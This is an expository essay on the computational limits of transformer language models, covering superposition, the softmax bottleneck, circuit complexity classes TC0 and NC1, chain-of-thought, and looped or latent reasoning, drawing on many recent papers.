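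Hu and colleagues emphasise that each word moves in its own direction. The main direction of variation accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance in the movements. More concrete words tended to stay closer to the average direction, and words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less. But much of the movement was shared. A word's movement was typically about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated movements would be near 90 degrees from it. At 45 degrees, half of a movement's squared length lies along the average direction.

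The differences between words carried over from one model to another, so they weren't just noise. Hu and colleagues predicted how a word would move in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, by finding which other words moved similarly to it in Qwen2.5-7B and taking a weighted average of those words' movements in Llama. These predictions were better than ones made with shuffled weights, and the same was true for two other models.

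These results are compatible with superposition. A prompt about sensory properties could activate a feature for sourness in "lemon" and one for loudness in "thunder", which would move the two words in different directions even if each feature had its own fixed direction. But the results show that a concept in the everyday sense, such as a lemon, isn't a single fixed direction, so the number of available directions isn't the number of concepts a model can have.

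### Does width hold models back?

The vectors have plenty of room for information. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and recording which 100 of a million features are active takes only about 1,500. The geometry doesn't look restrictive either, since even a billion directions would fit into 4,096 dimensions at a tolerance of about 0.15. For comparison, Adler and Shavit report that Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders to find about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and thought the full number was likely orders of magnitude higher. Such lists aren't reliable counts of the features a model uses.

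Width still affects how accurately a model can read its features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy models of different widths. When superposition was strong, the reconstruction error was roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is the width, over a wide range of feature frequencies, so doubling the width roughly halved the error. This fits the geometry of random directions, whose average squared cosine is also 1/d. When superposition was weak, the models represented only the most frequent features, and the error came mainly from the ones they left out.

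Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in four families of open language models, where the prediction error attributed to width d fell roughly as 1/d^0.91. This suggests that accuracy improves gradually with width, rather than jumping when the model has room for new concepts. But wider models usually also have more layers and parameters, and Shi and colleagues note that a matching exponent isn't enough to identify the cause.

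So if a model lacks a common concept, the width of its vectors is probably not the reason. Width is more likely to matter when many features must be active at once, or when a concept is so rare that representing it barely reduces the training loss. To show that a model lacks a concept because its vectors are too short, researchers would have to train wider versions on the same text, changing as little else as possible, and find that these learn the concept.

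## Does the output vocabulary limit what a model can say or learn?

A model can express a concept held in its final vector only through the output layer. It can spell out words missing from its vocabulary using several tokens, so missing words aren't what limits it. But the vocabulary has far more tokens than the vector has dimensions, so the tokens' scores can't vary independently. The same mismatch affects training, because corrections must pass back through the output layer to reach the rest of the network.

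### The softmax bottleneck

Suppose a model's final vector is a single number x, and its three tokens have the output weights −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are −x, 0 and x. The third token scores highest when x is positive, the first when x is negative, and all three tie when x is zero. The middle token can never score highest on its own, and its probability can't exceed one third. Different weights would only change which token is in the middle.

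Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, described the general problem, naming it after the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Take N contexts and V tokens, and let d be the width of the final vector. The scores form a matrix with a row for each context and a column for each token:

S = XWᵀ

Here X contains the N final vectors and W the V rows of the output layer. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. The score matrix S has rank at most d. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts a constant from each row, which adds at most 1 to the rank. If the true log-probabilities form a matrix of rank higher than d + 1, no weights can reproduce all of them, which makes this an expressive limit in the strict sense.

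Yang and colleagues suspected that language exceeds the rank limit because predictions depend so much on context. For example, "Korea" often follows "north" in international news, but rarely in a textbook on American history. They computed several probability distributions for each context and averaged them, and the resulting distribution isn't subject to the same limit. In recurrent networks only a few hundred numbers wide, this reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, to 47.69 on a standard collection of news text. The best earlier result was 51.1.

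### Why the limit is weaker than it sounds

A model whose final vector has only two dimensions can make any token the most likely. Suppose the tokens' weight vectors are at different points on a circle of radius 1, and the final vector is x = αwᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight vector of token i and α is positive. Token i then scores α, and every other token gets a lower score, equal to α times the cosine of the angle between its weight vector and wᵢ. With three tokens spaced evenly around the circle and α = 2, the scores are 2, −1 and −1, and the first token has a probability of 0.91. For a vocabulary of V tokens, raising α from zero moves token i's probability from 1/V towards 1. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, use this construction to prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token the right probability, however large the vocabulary.

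The proof assumes exact arithmetic. With 100,000 tokens on one circle, α would have to be in the billions to separate a token from its neighbours. Real models have far more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 directions fit with cosines below about 0.11, and an α of about 18 is enough to give any one token a probability of 99%.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) explains that a token can never get the highest score if its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, the region they enclose. Such a vector is a weighted average of the others, so the token's score is the same average of their scores and can't exceed the highest of them. In high dimensions, random points rarely enclose one another, and Godey and Artzi cite a study that found this problem to be rare in language models.

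Basri and Jacobs (2026) proved in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even an output layer with random weights can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens.

The limit does rule out most complete rankings of the vocabulary. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas et al., 2026) reports that a random output layer with seven tokens and three dimensions could produce only 352 of the 5,040 conceivable orders. The proportion shrinks extremely fast as models grow, so a complete ranking can identify the model that produced it. None of 100 rankings taken from a small Pythia model was possible for the same model after one more training step. However, the chat version of Olmo 3 8B could reproduce a ranking from the original model down to the 2,480th token. The order of tokens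 below that point hardly ever affects the text a model produces.

The softmax function makes a narrow output layer more useful because it exponentiates the scores. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary two-layer transformers with versions that could only mix a fixed set of probability distributions. At the same narrow width, the ordinary models predicted text better.

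Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested whether the rank limit explains the errors of real models. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from the training text of the Pythia models and counted which tokens followed each one. An optimiser then chose a vector of 2,560 numbers for each string, and one output layer shared by all the strings, to match these counts as closely as possible. No transformer had to compute the vectors, so the rank limit was the only constraint. The result matched the counts far better than any Pythia model did, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. On this sample, then, most of the mismatch comes from how trained models compute their vectors. But Pythia made about 300 billion predictions in training, and Izzo leaves open whether a much larger sample would fit as well.

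### The training signal

*Lost in Backpropagation* argues that the output layer does more harm during training. Training reduces the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the right token. The gradient with respect to the scores, which shows how changing each score would change the loss, is

gᵢ = pᵢ − 1 for the right token, and gᵢ = pᵢ for every other token

To adjust the earlier layers, training needs the gradient with respect to the final vector, which is

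g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + g_V w_V

This compresses V numbers into d. In the one-dimensional example, suppose x is 1 and the middle token is right. The probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the gradient on the scores is 0.09, −0.76 and 0.67. The entry with the largest magnitude belongs to the middle token, but that token's weight is 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. The earlier layers receive only 0.67 − 0.09 = 0.58, which pushes x down.

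Godey and Artzi measured this compression in five families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They report that the output layer destroys 95 to 99% of the gradient's norm, meaning its length. That doesn't leave only 1 to 5%. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so as fractions f and c of the original length they satisfy

f² + c² = 1

In the example, the lost part is 92% as long as the whole gradient, and the surviving part is 40% as long. By the same calculation, a loss of 95 to 99% leaves 14 to 31% of the length. This is still severe compression, and more than the model's width requires. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions could capture 70% of the gradient, but trained output layers don't align with those directions.

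A small training step can change the matrix of scores by a matrix of rank at most 2d, where d is the length of the final vectors, because changing the output weights and changing the final vectors each contribute rank at most d. Godey and Artzi prove that, under mild conditions, the ideal change has a rank close to V, the vocabulary size. When V is much larger than 2d, the step therefore can't fully match the ideal change.

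To measure the effect on training, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens each. All had the same six-layer transformer, with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152. They differed only in the output layer, which reduced the final vector to k numbers before computing the scores, with k ranging from 32 to 4,096. The model with k = 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with k = 32 after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the 11 billion. That comparison is between the smallest and largest k, and most of the gain in average benchmark score came well before the largest. The average rose from 42.0 at k = 32 to 49.1 at k = 256, and then only to 50.8 at k = 4,096.

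A second experiment used an artificial language called SpamLang, in which every text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A model only has to copy the previous token, and the circle construction shows that suitable weights exist for any number of symbols. Godey and Artzi trained transformers with a width of 576 on 41 million tokens of SpamLang. The models learned the task with 1,024 symbols, but with 131,072 they failed at every learning rate tested. The failed models' samples started with the right symbol and then drifted to others. This failure is a limit on learning, since the architecture can express the solution.

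### Is the compression really to blame?

Reducing the final vector to k numbers restricts both the scores a model can produce and the gradient that reaches its earlier layers, so the 2-billion-parameter experiment can't separate the two effects. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) separated them in much smaller models. One version restricted only that gradient and left the scores and the training of the output layer unchanged. The other used a restricted output layer, like Godey and Artzi's. The table shows how much each version raised the loss on held-out text, averaged over five runs.

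| Model | Directions kept | Only the gradient restricted | Output layer restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads bytes, width 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Reads bytes, width 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Reads bytes, width 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Reads tokens, width 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Murugan emphasises that restricting the output layer does more harm than narrowing the gradient alone. If larger models behave the same way, the gradient can't explain all of the 16-fold difference. But the table also partly supports Godey and Artzi, since narrowing the gradient made learning worse even when the scores were unrestricted. With only four directions, the narrower gradient accounted for about two thirds of the total harm.

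A more basic objection is that removing directions that normally reach the earlier layers doesn't show that adding the cancelled ones would help. The compressed gradient is the exact gradient for the final vector. With the current output weights, a small step in any other direction would reduce the loss more slowly. The cancelled part still trains the output layer. In the one-dimensional example, the −0.76 on the middle token has no effect on x, but it raises that token's weight. When Murugan removed the cancelled part from the output layer's training, the loss rose by 0.625, more than in any case in the table.

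SpamLang has a different confound, because a larger vocabulary also means fewer examples per symbol. Godey and Artzi calculate that with 131,072 symbols, each one appears about 300 times in training. But every text repeats its symbol 64 times, so a model sees only about five separate texts per symbol. To test whether this matters, Murugan trained a simple network to map each symbol to another fixed symbol. The network reached 100% accuracy with 128 separate examples per symbol, but only 27% with two examples each repeated 64 times, although the number of training positions was the same. A transformer could in principle learn a general rule for copying, which this network couldn't, so the test doesn't prove that models failed on SpamLang for lack of examples.

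Murugan also enlarged the vocabulary from 256 to 4,096 tokens without changing the data, by adding tokens that were never the right answer. The loss barely changed. But a model can easily learn to avoid tokens that never occur, so a vocabulary of that size whose tokens do occur might still cause problems.

The compression is well established, but it's unclear how much it hurts models in practice. The first attempts to get around it didn't improve training. Godey and Artzi tried three changes, and all of them slowed training down. Murugan tried several extra routes, but none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. Murugan's largest model had only 2.3 million parameters, so the same routes might work differently in large models.

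### How many different texts can a model produce?

The limits so far concern one prediction at a time. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, instead count the complete texts that a model can produce if it always chooses the highest-scoring token. They allow a prompt to consist of any m vectors, whether or not these correspond to real tokens. If each number in a vector lies between −r and r, and the model can't distinguish numbers closer together than ε, then the number of different outputs is at most

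(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

This holds because there are no more distinguishable prompts than that, and each one leads to a single output. There are Vⁿ possible texts of n tokens, so some of them must be out of reach once

n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

Beyond this length, the share of texts the model can produce falls exponentially. For example, with a width of 2,048 and 65,536 distinguishable values for each number, one prompt vector holds 32,768 bits. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits, so the threshold is about 1,900 tokens per prompt vector.

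Meyer and colleagues tested this on models from four families, with up to 3 billion parameters. They kept each model's weights fixed and searched for between one and five prompt vectors that would make it reproduce a given text exactly. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the search nearly always succeeded for texts up to a threshold length, beyond which the success rate fell quickly. This threshold grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of prompt vectors, as the formula predicts. It was higher for passages from books than for random tokens, presumably because the model can already predict part of a book. Even after refinements, the theoretical threshold was about 5 to 11 times the measured one. The search can miss a prompt that works, which may explain part of this gap.

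A simpler count gives a stricter limit for ordinary prompts. There are only Vᵐ prompts of m tokens, so they can produce at most Vᵐ different outputs. The same is true of any deterministic program, so we learn little about transformers from this limit. It also doesn't rule out other texts when a model samples tokens according to their probabilities, although Meyer and colleagues show that a text the model can't reach without sampling can't have a probability above 50%.

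They also prove that the number of possible outputs is finite even when prompts can be any length, under a stronger assumption about which prompts a model can tell apart. They connect this to a copying test in which models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens copied short strings almost perfectly but failed abruptly on longer ones. The theorem probably doesn't explain that failure, because its length threshold grows exponentially with the model's width. For a model hundreds of numbers wide, the threshold is far longer than any string in the test. Failing to copy a string that fits in the context window looks more like a learning limit.

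### Other output layers

Averaging several distributions, as Yang and colleagues did, loosens the limit on what a model can express but doesn't let more of the gradient reach the earlier layers. Godey and Artzi point out that any function that computes scores from d numbers passes back a gradient of at most d numbers.

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the large output layer with several smaller ones. Each token has a code of a few numbers, such as 12, 40, 56 for "cat", and the model predicts these one after another. Four numbers with about 16,000 possible values each allow some 65 quadrillion codes, so engineers can add tokens without adding parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the better of two versions beat ordinary models on nine of ten benchmarks, but at 100 million, an ordinary model with four extra layers did better on half of them. Xue and colleagues designed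 the system to save parameters and handle new vocabulary, and their results don't show whether it improves the training signal.

A follow-up by Godey and Artzi (2026), *Copy-Paste Language Models*, addresses the training signal directly by adding a second output layer that points to an earlier position in the text and copies the token there. The final prediction is a weighted average:

p = (1 − λ) · p(ordinary) + λ · p(copy)

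The model computes a new weight λ for each prediction. The copy layer scores positions in the context rather than the whole vocabulary, so it compresses the gradient much less, especially near the start of a text. It could help often, since about 60% of tokens in a common training dataset have appeared earlier in their context. Models of 1.7 billion parameters with this layer reached the same loss as ordinary ones with between half and four fifths as much training. Small models with a copy layer also solved SpamLang at every vocabulary size up to 512,000, where an ordinary model was right only 34% of the time. This result doesn't settle the dispute over SpamLang, because a model that can point to the previous token doesn't need to learn each symbol separately.

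Two controls give better evidence that the gradient matters. When Godey and Artzi stopped the copy layer's gradient from reaching the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared. The copy layer didn't help byte-level models, whose vocabulary is smaller than their width. Both results fit the gradient explanation but could have other causes. Blocking the gradient prevents the earlier layers from learning to support copying, and copying a single byte may be less useful than copying a word. The copy layer also improved predictions of tokens that the model didn't copy. A wider gradient could explain this, but so could a change in how the model uses its attention. In one test, models with a copy layer used 4 attention heads for copying, while ordinary models used 13 to 15, so the copy layer may free some heads for other uses.

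## What can a model compute in one pass, and what do written steps add?

Before answering a hard question, a language model often writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. This helps because a model has a fixed number of layers. A model with 32 layers does 32 rounds of computation before each token, however many steps the problem requires.

### Why layers limit serial work

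A transformer can do a great deal in parallel, since each layer processes all positions of the prompt at once. But within a pass, information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. Attention in layer 21 reads the vectors that layer 20 produced at earlier positions, so a result from layer 20 can only affect layer 21 and above, at any position. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the model can do at most about as many steps in one pass as it has layers, however long the prompt is.

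A written token comes out of the last layer and goes into the first layer at the next position, so the model can use all 32 layers again for the next step.

Some tasks that people do step by step don't need a long chain of steps. People add long numbers column by column from right to left, because each column may pass on a carry. But each carry can also be worked out directly from the original digits. A column receives a carry exactly when the two digits in some column to its right add up to 10 or more and the digits in every column in between add up to 9. A computer can check this for all columns at the same time, so longer numbers don't need more rounds of computation.

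### TC0 and NC1

Complexity theorists describe such differences with circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a separate circuit for each input length n. The two classes of problems that matter here both use circuits of polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

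- *TC0* contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Except for NOT, the gates can have any number of inputs.
- *NC1* contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth may grow in proportion to log n, but each gate has at most two inputs.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Nobody has proved that NC1 contains anything more.

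The central theorem is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it writes no intermediate steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the proof. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit of constant depth and joins the circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit also has constant depth. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages over a number of positions that grows with the input.

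The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about the input, and it rests on three assumptions:

- **Precision.** Each number inside the model has a number of bits proportional to log n. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, which is not far from the 16 bits that real models often use. If the number of bits stays constant as n grows, the model is limited to AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. With unlimited precision it could do much more, but no real computer offers that.
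- **Attention.** The model uses the standard softmax attention, or a variant that averages over the highest-scoring positions. A variant that picks a single position is weaker and stays within AC0.
- **Input length.** Inputs can be arbitrarily long while the number of layers stays the same. Real models have a maximum length.

Because of the last assumption, we can use the theorem to determine how the depth a problem requires grows with its length, but not which problems of a given length a particular model will fail on.

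TC0 includes multi-digit addition, because constant depth is enough for the column check described above. The theorem therefore doesn't rule addition out, although *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the things that a constant-depth transformer can't compute.

### A ball under five cups

Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups in a row. Someone swaps the cups in places 2 and 4, then those in 1 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 2. The ball moves to place 4, then to place 1, stays there during the third swap, and ends up in place 2. If pₖ is the ball's place after swap k, and σₖ gives the new place for each old one, then

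pₖ = σₖ(pₖ₋₁)

Following the ball this way takes n rounds for n swaps, which is too many for a single pass once n exceeds the number of layers. A faster method combines swaps without knowing where the ball is. The first round works out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on. Each joint effect is one of the 120 possible rearrangements of five cups. The second round combines these results in pairs, and after about log₂ n rounds only one rearrangement is left, which shows where the cup from place 2 went. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million.

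The pairing method puts the problem in NC1. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) adapts earlier constructions to show that a transformer can use this method in one pass if its depth grows with log n. The proof covers any system with a fixed number of possible states, such as five places for a ball. If each round took two layers, 32 layers would be enough for 65,536 swaps. A model could therefore track the ball through a long sequence in one pass without contradicting the theorem, although training might not produce the weights to do so.

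Addition has a shortcut that takes a constant number of rounds however long the input is. So does tracking a ball under four cups as they are swapped, but probably not under five. By Barrington's theorem, any problem in NC1 can be turned into a polynomially long sequence of rearrangements of five objects that moves all five if the answer is yes and leaves them all in place if it is no. Following any one object therefore reveals the answer. Since any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps, a constant-depth method for tracking one ball under five cups would solve every problem in NC1. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) lists tracking rearrangements of five objects among the problems that researchers believe are outside TC0.

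The task becomes easy if the model writes down the place after each swap, one token at a time: "4", "1", "1", "2". For each token, it has to find the next swap and the last place it wrote, then look up the result in effectively a table of 50 entries (5 places times 10 possible swaps). The same few layers can do this for every swap, so depth no longer limits n, but the model has to write n tokens.

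### A barrier that rests on a conjecture

If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be the same class, the five-cup problem would have a constant-depth solution. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it was still unknown in August 2026 whether TC0 even differs from P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

That autumn, AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP differs from VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply instead of handling bits. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, also reports exact answers to how fast computers can multiply large matrices and how many linear gates a Fourier transform needs. Aaronson's list doesn't include TC0 versus NC1, and the VP result doesn't settle it. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026)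 that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. On 3 December, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow still saw no good approach to P versus NP, whereas Aaronson had come to feel that a proof was "not far".

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have proved that TC0 differs from NC1. Most complexity theorists expect that it does, so the five-cup barrier is a well-supported conjecture.

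One limit on transformers doesn't depend on any conjecture, but it has no practical force. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, describes a theorem that Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024. It concerns a task with L look-ups in a row, where each result determines what to look up next. A transformer with L layers fails at this task in a single pass if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

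Here H is the number of attention heads in each layer, d the width of a head, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the prompt. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. The right side only reaches this value when n has more than 10³⁴ digits.

### What each additional step buys

With a chain of thought, the limit on what a model can compute depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results. The table lists them for an input of n tokens and about log n bits of precision, though some of the results for unlimited steps need more precision.

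| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every problem that takes time proportional to n, and none that takes more than about n² |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that a Turing machine can compute |

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any algorithm by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. To imitate one, the model writes down the machine's new state, the symbol it puts on the tape and the direction it moves at each step. The model doesn't write out the tape, so it has to work out which symbol the machine is reading. It adds up the moves so far to find the current cell, finds the last time the machine was at that cell, and reads off what the machine wrote there.

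Most of these proofs use an idealised form of attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. A recent proof uses ordinary softmax attention and a model of fixed size, but the number of written steps grows exponentially with the machine's running time. Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this exponential growth by letting depth and width grow with the logarithm of the running time. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for their construction in contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

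They also show that a model can work with a much shorter context if it regularly replaces its written steps with a summary, because the context then only has to hold the machine's current memory, not its whole history. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search algorithm on Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept the full record failed once it passed a certain length. Larger models handled longer records, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

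### Can models learn to use the steps?

The results in the table show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Kraus and colleagues study what a transformer can learn from short examples and then apply to longer ones. A person who has learned to track a ball through 20 swaps can track it through 2,000 with enough time and paper.

The analysis uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how many earlier tokens have some property and compare the counts. Earlier work had linked C-RASP to an idealised learner that picks the simplest transformer fitting all training examples up to a given length. If a C-RASP program can solve a task, this learner eventually finds a solution that also works on longer inputs. Experiments with real transformers have mostly fit this pattern, and models tend to fail on longer inputs when no C-RASP program can solve the task.

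Kraus and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP program can produce the written steps and the answer, the problem is in TC0. Chains of thought can take a transformer beyond TC0, but apparently it can't learn to do this in a way that extends to longer inputs. For a problem outside TC0, the idealised learner keeps failing on some longer inputs no matter how long the training examples get. The theorem doesn't establish how far beyond the training length these failures start.

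In the cups example, when the model writes the ball's place after swap k, the swap it needs is about n tokens back, where n is the total number of swaps. A model trained on up to 50 swaps has never had to look back 500 tokens. It can't search for the right swap by content either, because there are only ten kinds of swap and each occurs many times.

The theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary. As a remedy, Kraus and colleagues propose letting the vocabulary grow with the problem. Each item in the input gets its own label, which they call a signpost token. The model writes the label next to each step and finds the next item by matching labels instead of counting positions.

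A second change to the format helps with values that are overwritten many times, such as the cells of a Turing machine's tape. Each time a value changes, the model writes down both the old value and the new one. If a cell has gone from 0 to 1, back to 0 and then to 1 again, there have been two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the cell must now contain 1. The model can work this out by counting, without finding the latest entry. With both format changes, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on inputs longer than those it trained on.

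In experiments, small transformers that wrote ordinary steps did not generalise to longer inputs on three tasks, including tracking rearrangements. Signposts and recorded changes improved generalisation, and similar formats also helped when used to prompt existing models of up to 70 billion parameters. Real models have fixed vocabularies, so the ceiling strictly applies to them, but a hundred thousand different tokens are enough to label quite a long list.

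It may be impossible to calculate in advance how long training examples must be for a model to generalize to longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP in general, this length grows faster than any computable function. The paper also gives a computable but exponential bound for transformers with fixed numerical precision.

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) applies the TC0 limit to human language. It considers a fragment of English built from "true", "false", "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that". These phrases can be nested to any depth, and deciding whether the resulting sentence is true is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed vocabulary can't learn from shorter examples how to interpret all such sentences.

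The argument depends on unlimited nesting. Wei reports that recursion in natural language rarely goes deeper than five levels and that a leading benchmark stops at twelve, but argues that the rules of grammar set no limit. A model that handled twelve levels and failed at fifty would not meet Wei's definition, though hardly anyone would notice in conversation. Signposts also help with this kind of problem if they mark the order in which to evaluate the parts, but they then reveal some of the sentence's structure.

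### When written steps help and when they hurt

Kurtulush compared direct answers with chains of thought in three open models from 2024, using 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and all 164 from a fifth. Direct answers were limited to 32 tokens on most tasks, 64 on the harder maths problems and 256 on programming tasks, while chains of thought could run to 2,048. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for direct answers and then for chains of thought.

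| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

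Written steps helped a lot in maths and very little in general knowledge and science. Within maths, the benefit grew with the number of steps a problem needed. Without written steps, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about 54% of GSM8K problems that took up to three calculations, 18% of those that took four to six, and only 1 of the 14 that took seven or more. With written steps, it stayed above 90% in all three groups. On MATH, its accuracy without written steps fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on those with at least seven, while its accuracy with them fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%.

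On a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers, the gap between direct answers and answers with written steps was still 60 to 65 percentage points in all three models, so memorised answers don't explain this pattern.

Kurtulush assigns the maths problems to a complexity class thought to be far above TC0, and the knowledge and science questions to TC0. These labels don't mean much, because complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger without limit, and GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps. The experiments also don't separate the effect of writing down intermediate results from that of having more computation, as Kurtulush acknowledges. They do support the more modest conclusion that these models could manage a few dependent steps without writing, and that written steps made them much less sensitive to the number of dependent steps a problem required.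 How far newer models get without writing would have to be tested separately.

Explaining first did clear harm only in programming, where it lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by almost 29 points. Kurtulush does not explain the drop. The direct condition allowed 256 tokens of code, and code is itself a series of written steps, so the comparison was really between coding straight away and explaining first. The paper also reports accuracy on these tasks by depth, but the figures for direct answers average about 16%, which doesn't fit the overall score of 62.2%. The maths results are therefore better evidence about depth.

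### Feeding vectors back instead of words

A model can also get more serial steps without writing more text. A *looped transformer* passes its vector through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If F stands for the block, three loops turn the vector x into

F(F(F(x)))

Looping adds depth without adding parameters. A fixed number of loops gives a fixed depth, so the TC0 theorem still applies. But engineers can use more loops for longer inputs, and a number proportional to log n gives the pairing method for the cups enough rounds.

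Loops and written steps can also replace one another. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) construct a looped transformer that simulates a Turing machine with r loops per token. It writes 1/r as many tokens as the same simulation without loops and needs a context 1/r as long. A model that tracked the cups with ten loops per token would write down the ball's place after every tenth swap, so 1,000 swaps would take 100 tokens. The length of a written chain of thought therefore may not reflect how many steps the model has taken.

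Zhou and Lu present a proof but no experiments. Their construction assumes that the model's memory starts with the right values, and they don't count the work of putting them there. They also suspect that such a model would be hard to train, because next-token prediction directly corrects only the steps that appear as text. In the example, nine of every ten steps would get no direct correction.

The technique may already be in commercial use. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth".

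In *continuous latent reasoning*, the model works through a series of positions, as in a chain of thought, but the software skips the output layer and feeds the final vector back in as the input at the next position, so the steps leave no readable text. Each position still adds a full pass of serial depth because the vector, like a written token, goes from the last layer to the first.

### 17 bits against 65,536

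A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, as much as 3,855 such tokens. For several reasons, the usable gain from feeding back vectors instead of tokens is much smaller than this ratio suggests.

Many of those bits make no difference to what the model does. Brösamle and Eckstein note that engineers often round a model's internal numbers to 16 or even 8 bits with little effect on its performance. In their constructions, every entry of the residual stream is −1, 0 or 1. A vector of 4,096 such entries holds at most about 6,500 bits, which is enough to simulate a Turing machine. Later layers must also be able to read the vector's contents. If they read it as a set of features with only a few active at once, the usable information is smaller still.

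Besides the token, later positions can also use attention to read the vectors that every layer computed at earlier positions, as long as they use the information in a higher layer. Only information that has to go back to the early layers must pass through the token, and for many tasks that is very little. The ball's place is one of five possibilities, which takes 2.3 bits, and the arrangement of all five cups takes 6.9 bits, so a wider channel would not help with the cups.

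Passing a vector to the next step instead of a token could help when the intermediate result is large. A partly filled Sudoku grid has 81 cells, each blank or holding one of nine digits, so specifying it takes about 269 bits. That requires at least 16 tokens, or 81 if the model writes one cell at a time, whereas a single vector could hold the whole grid. But written tokens stay in the context, where the model can reread them, so a long chain of thought can store a lot even though each token carries little.

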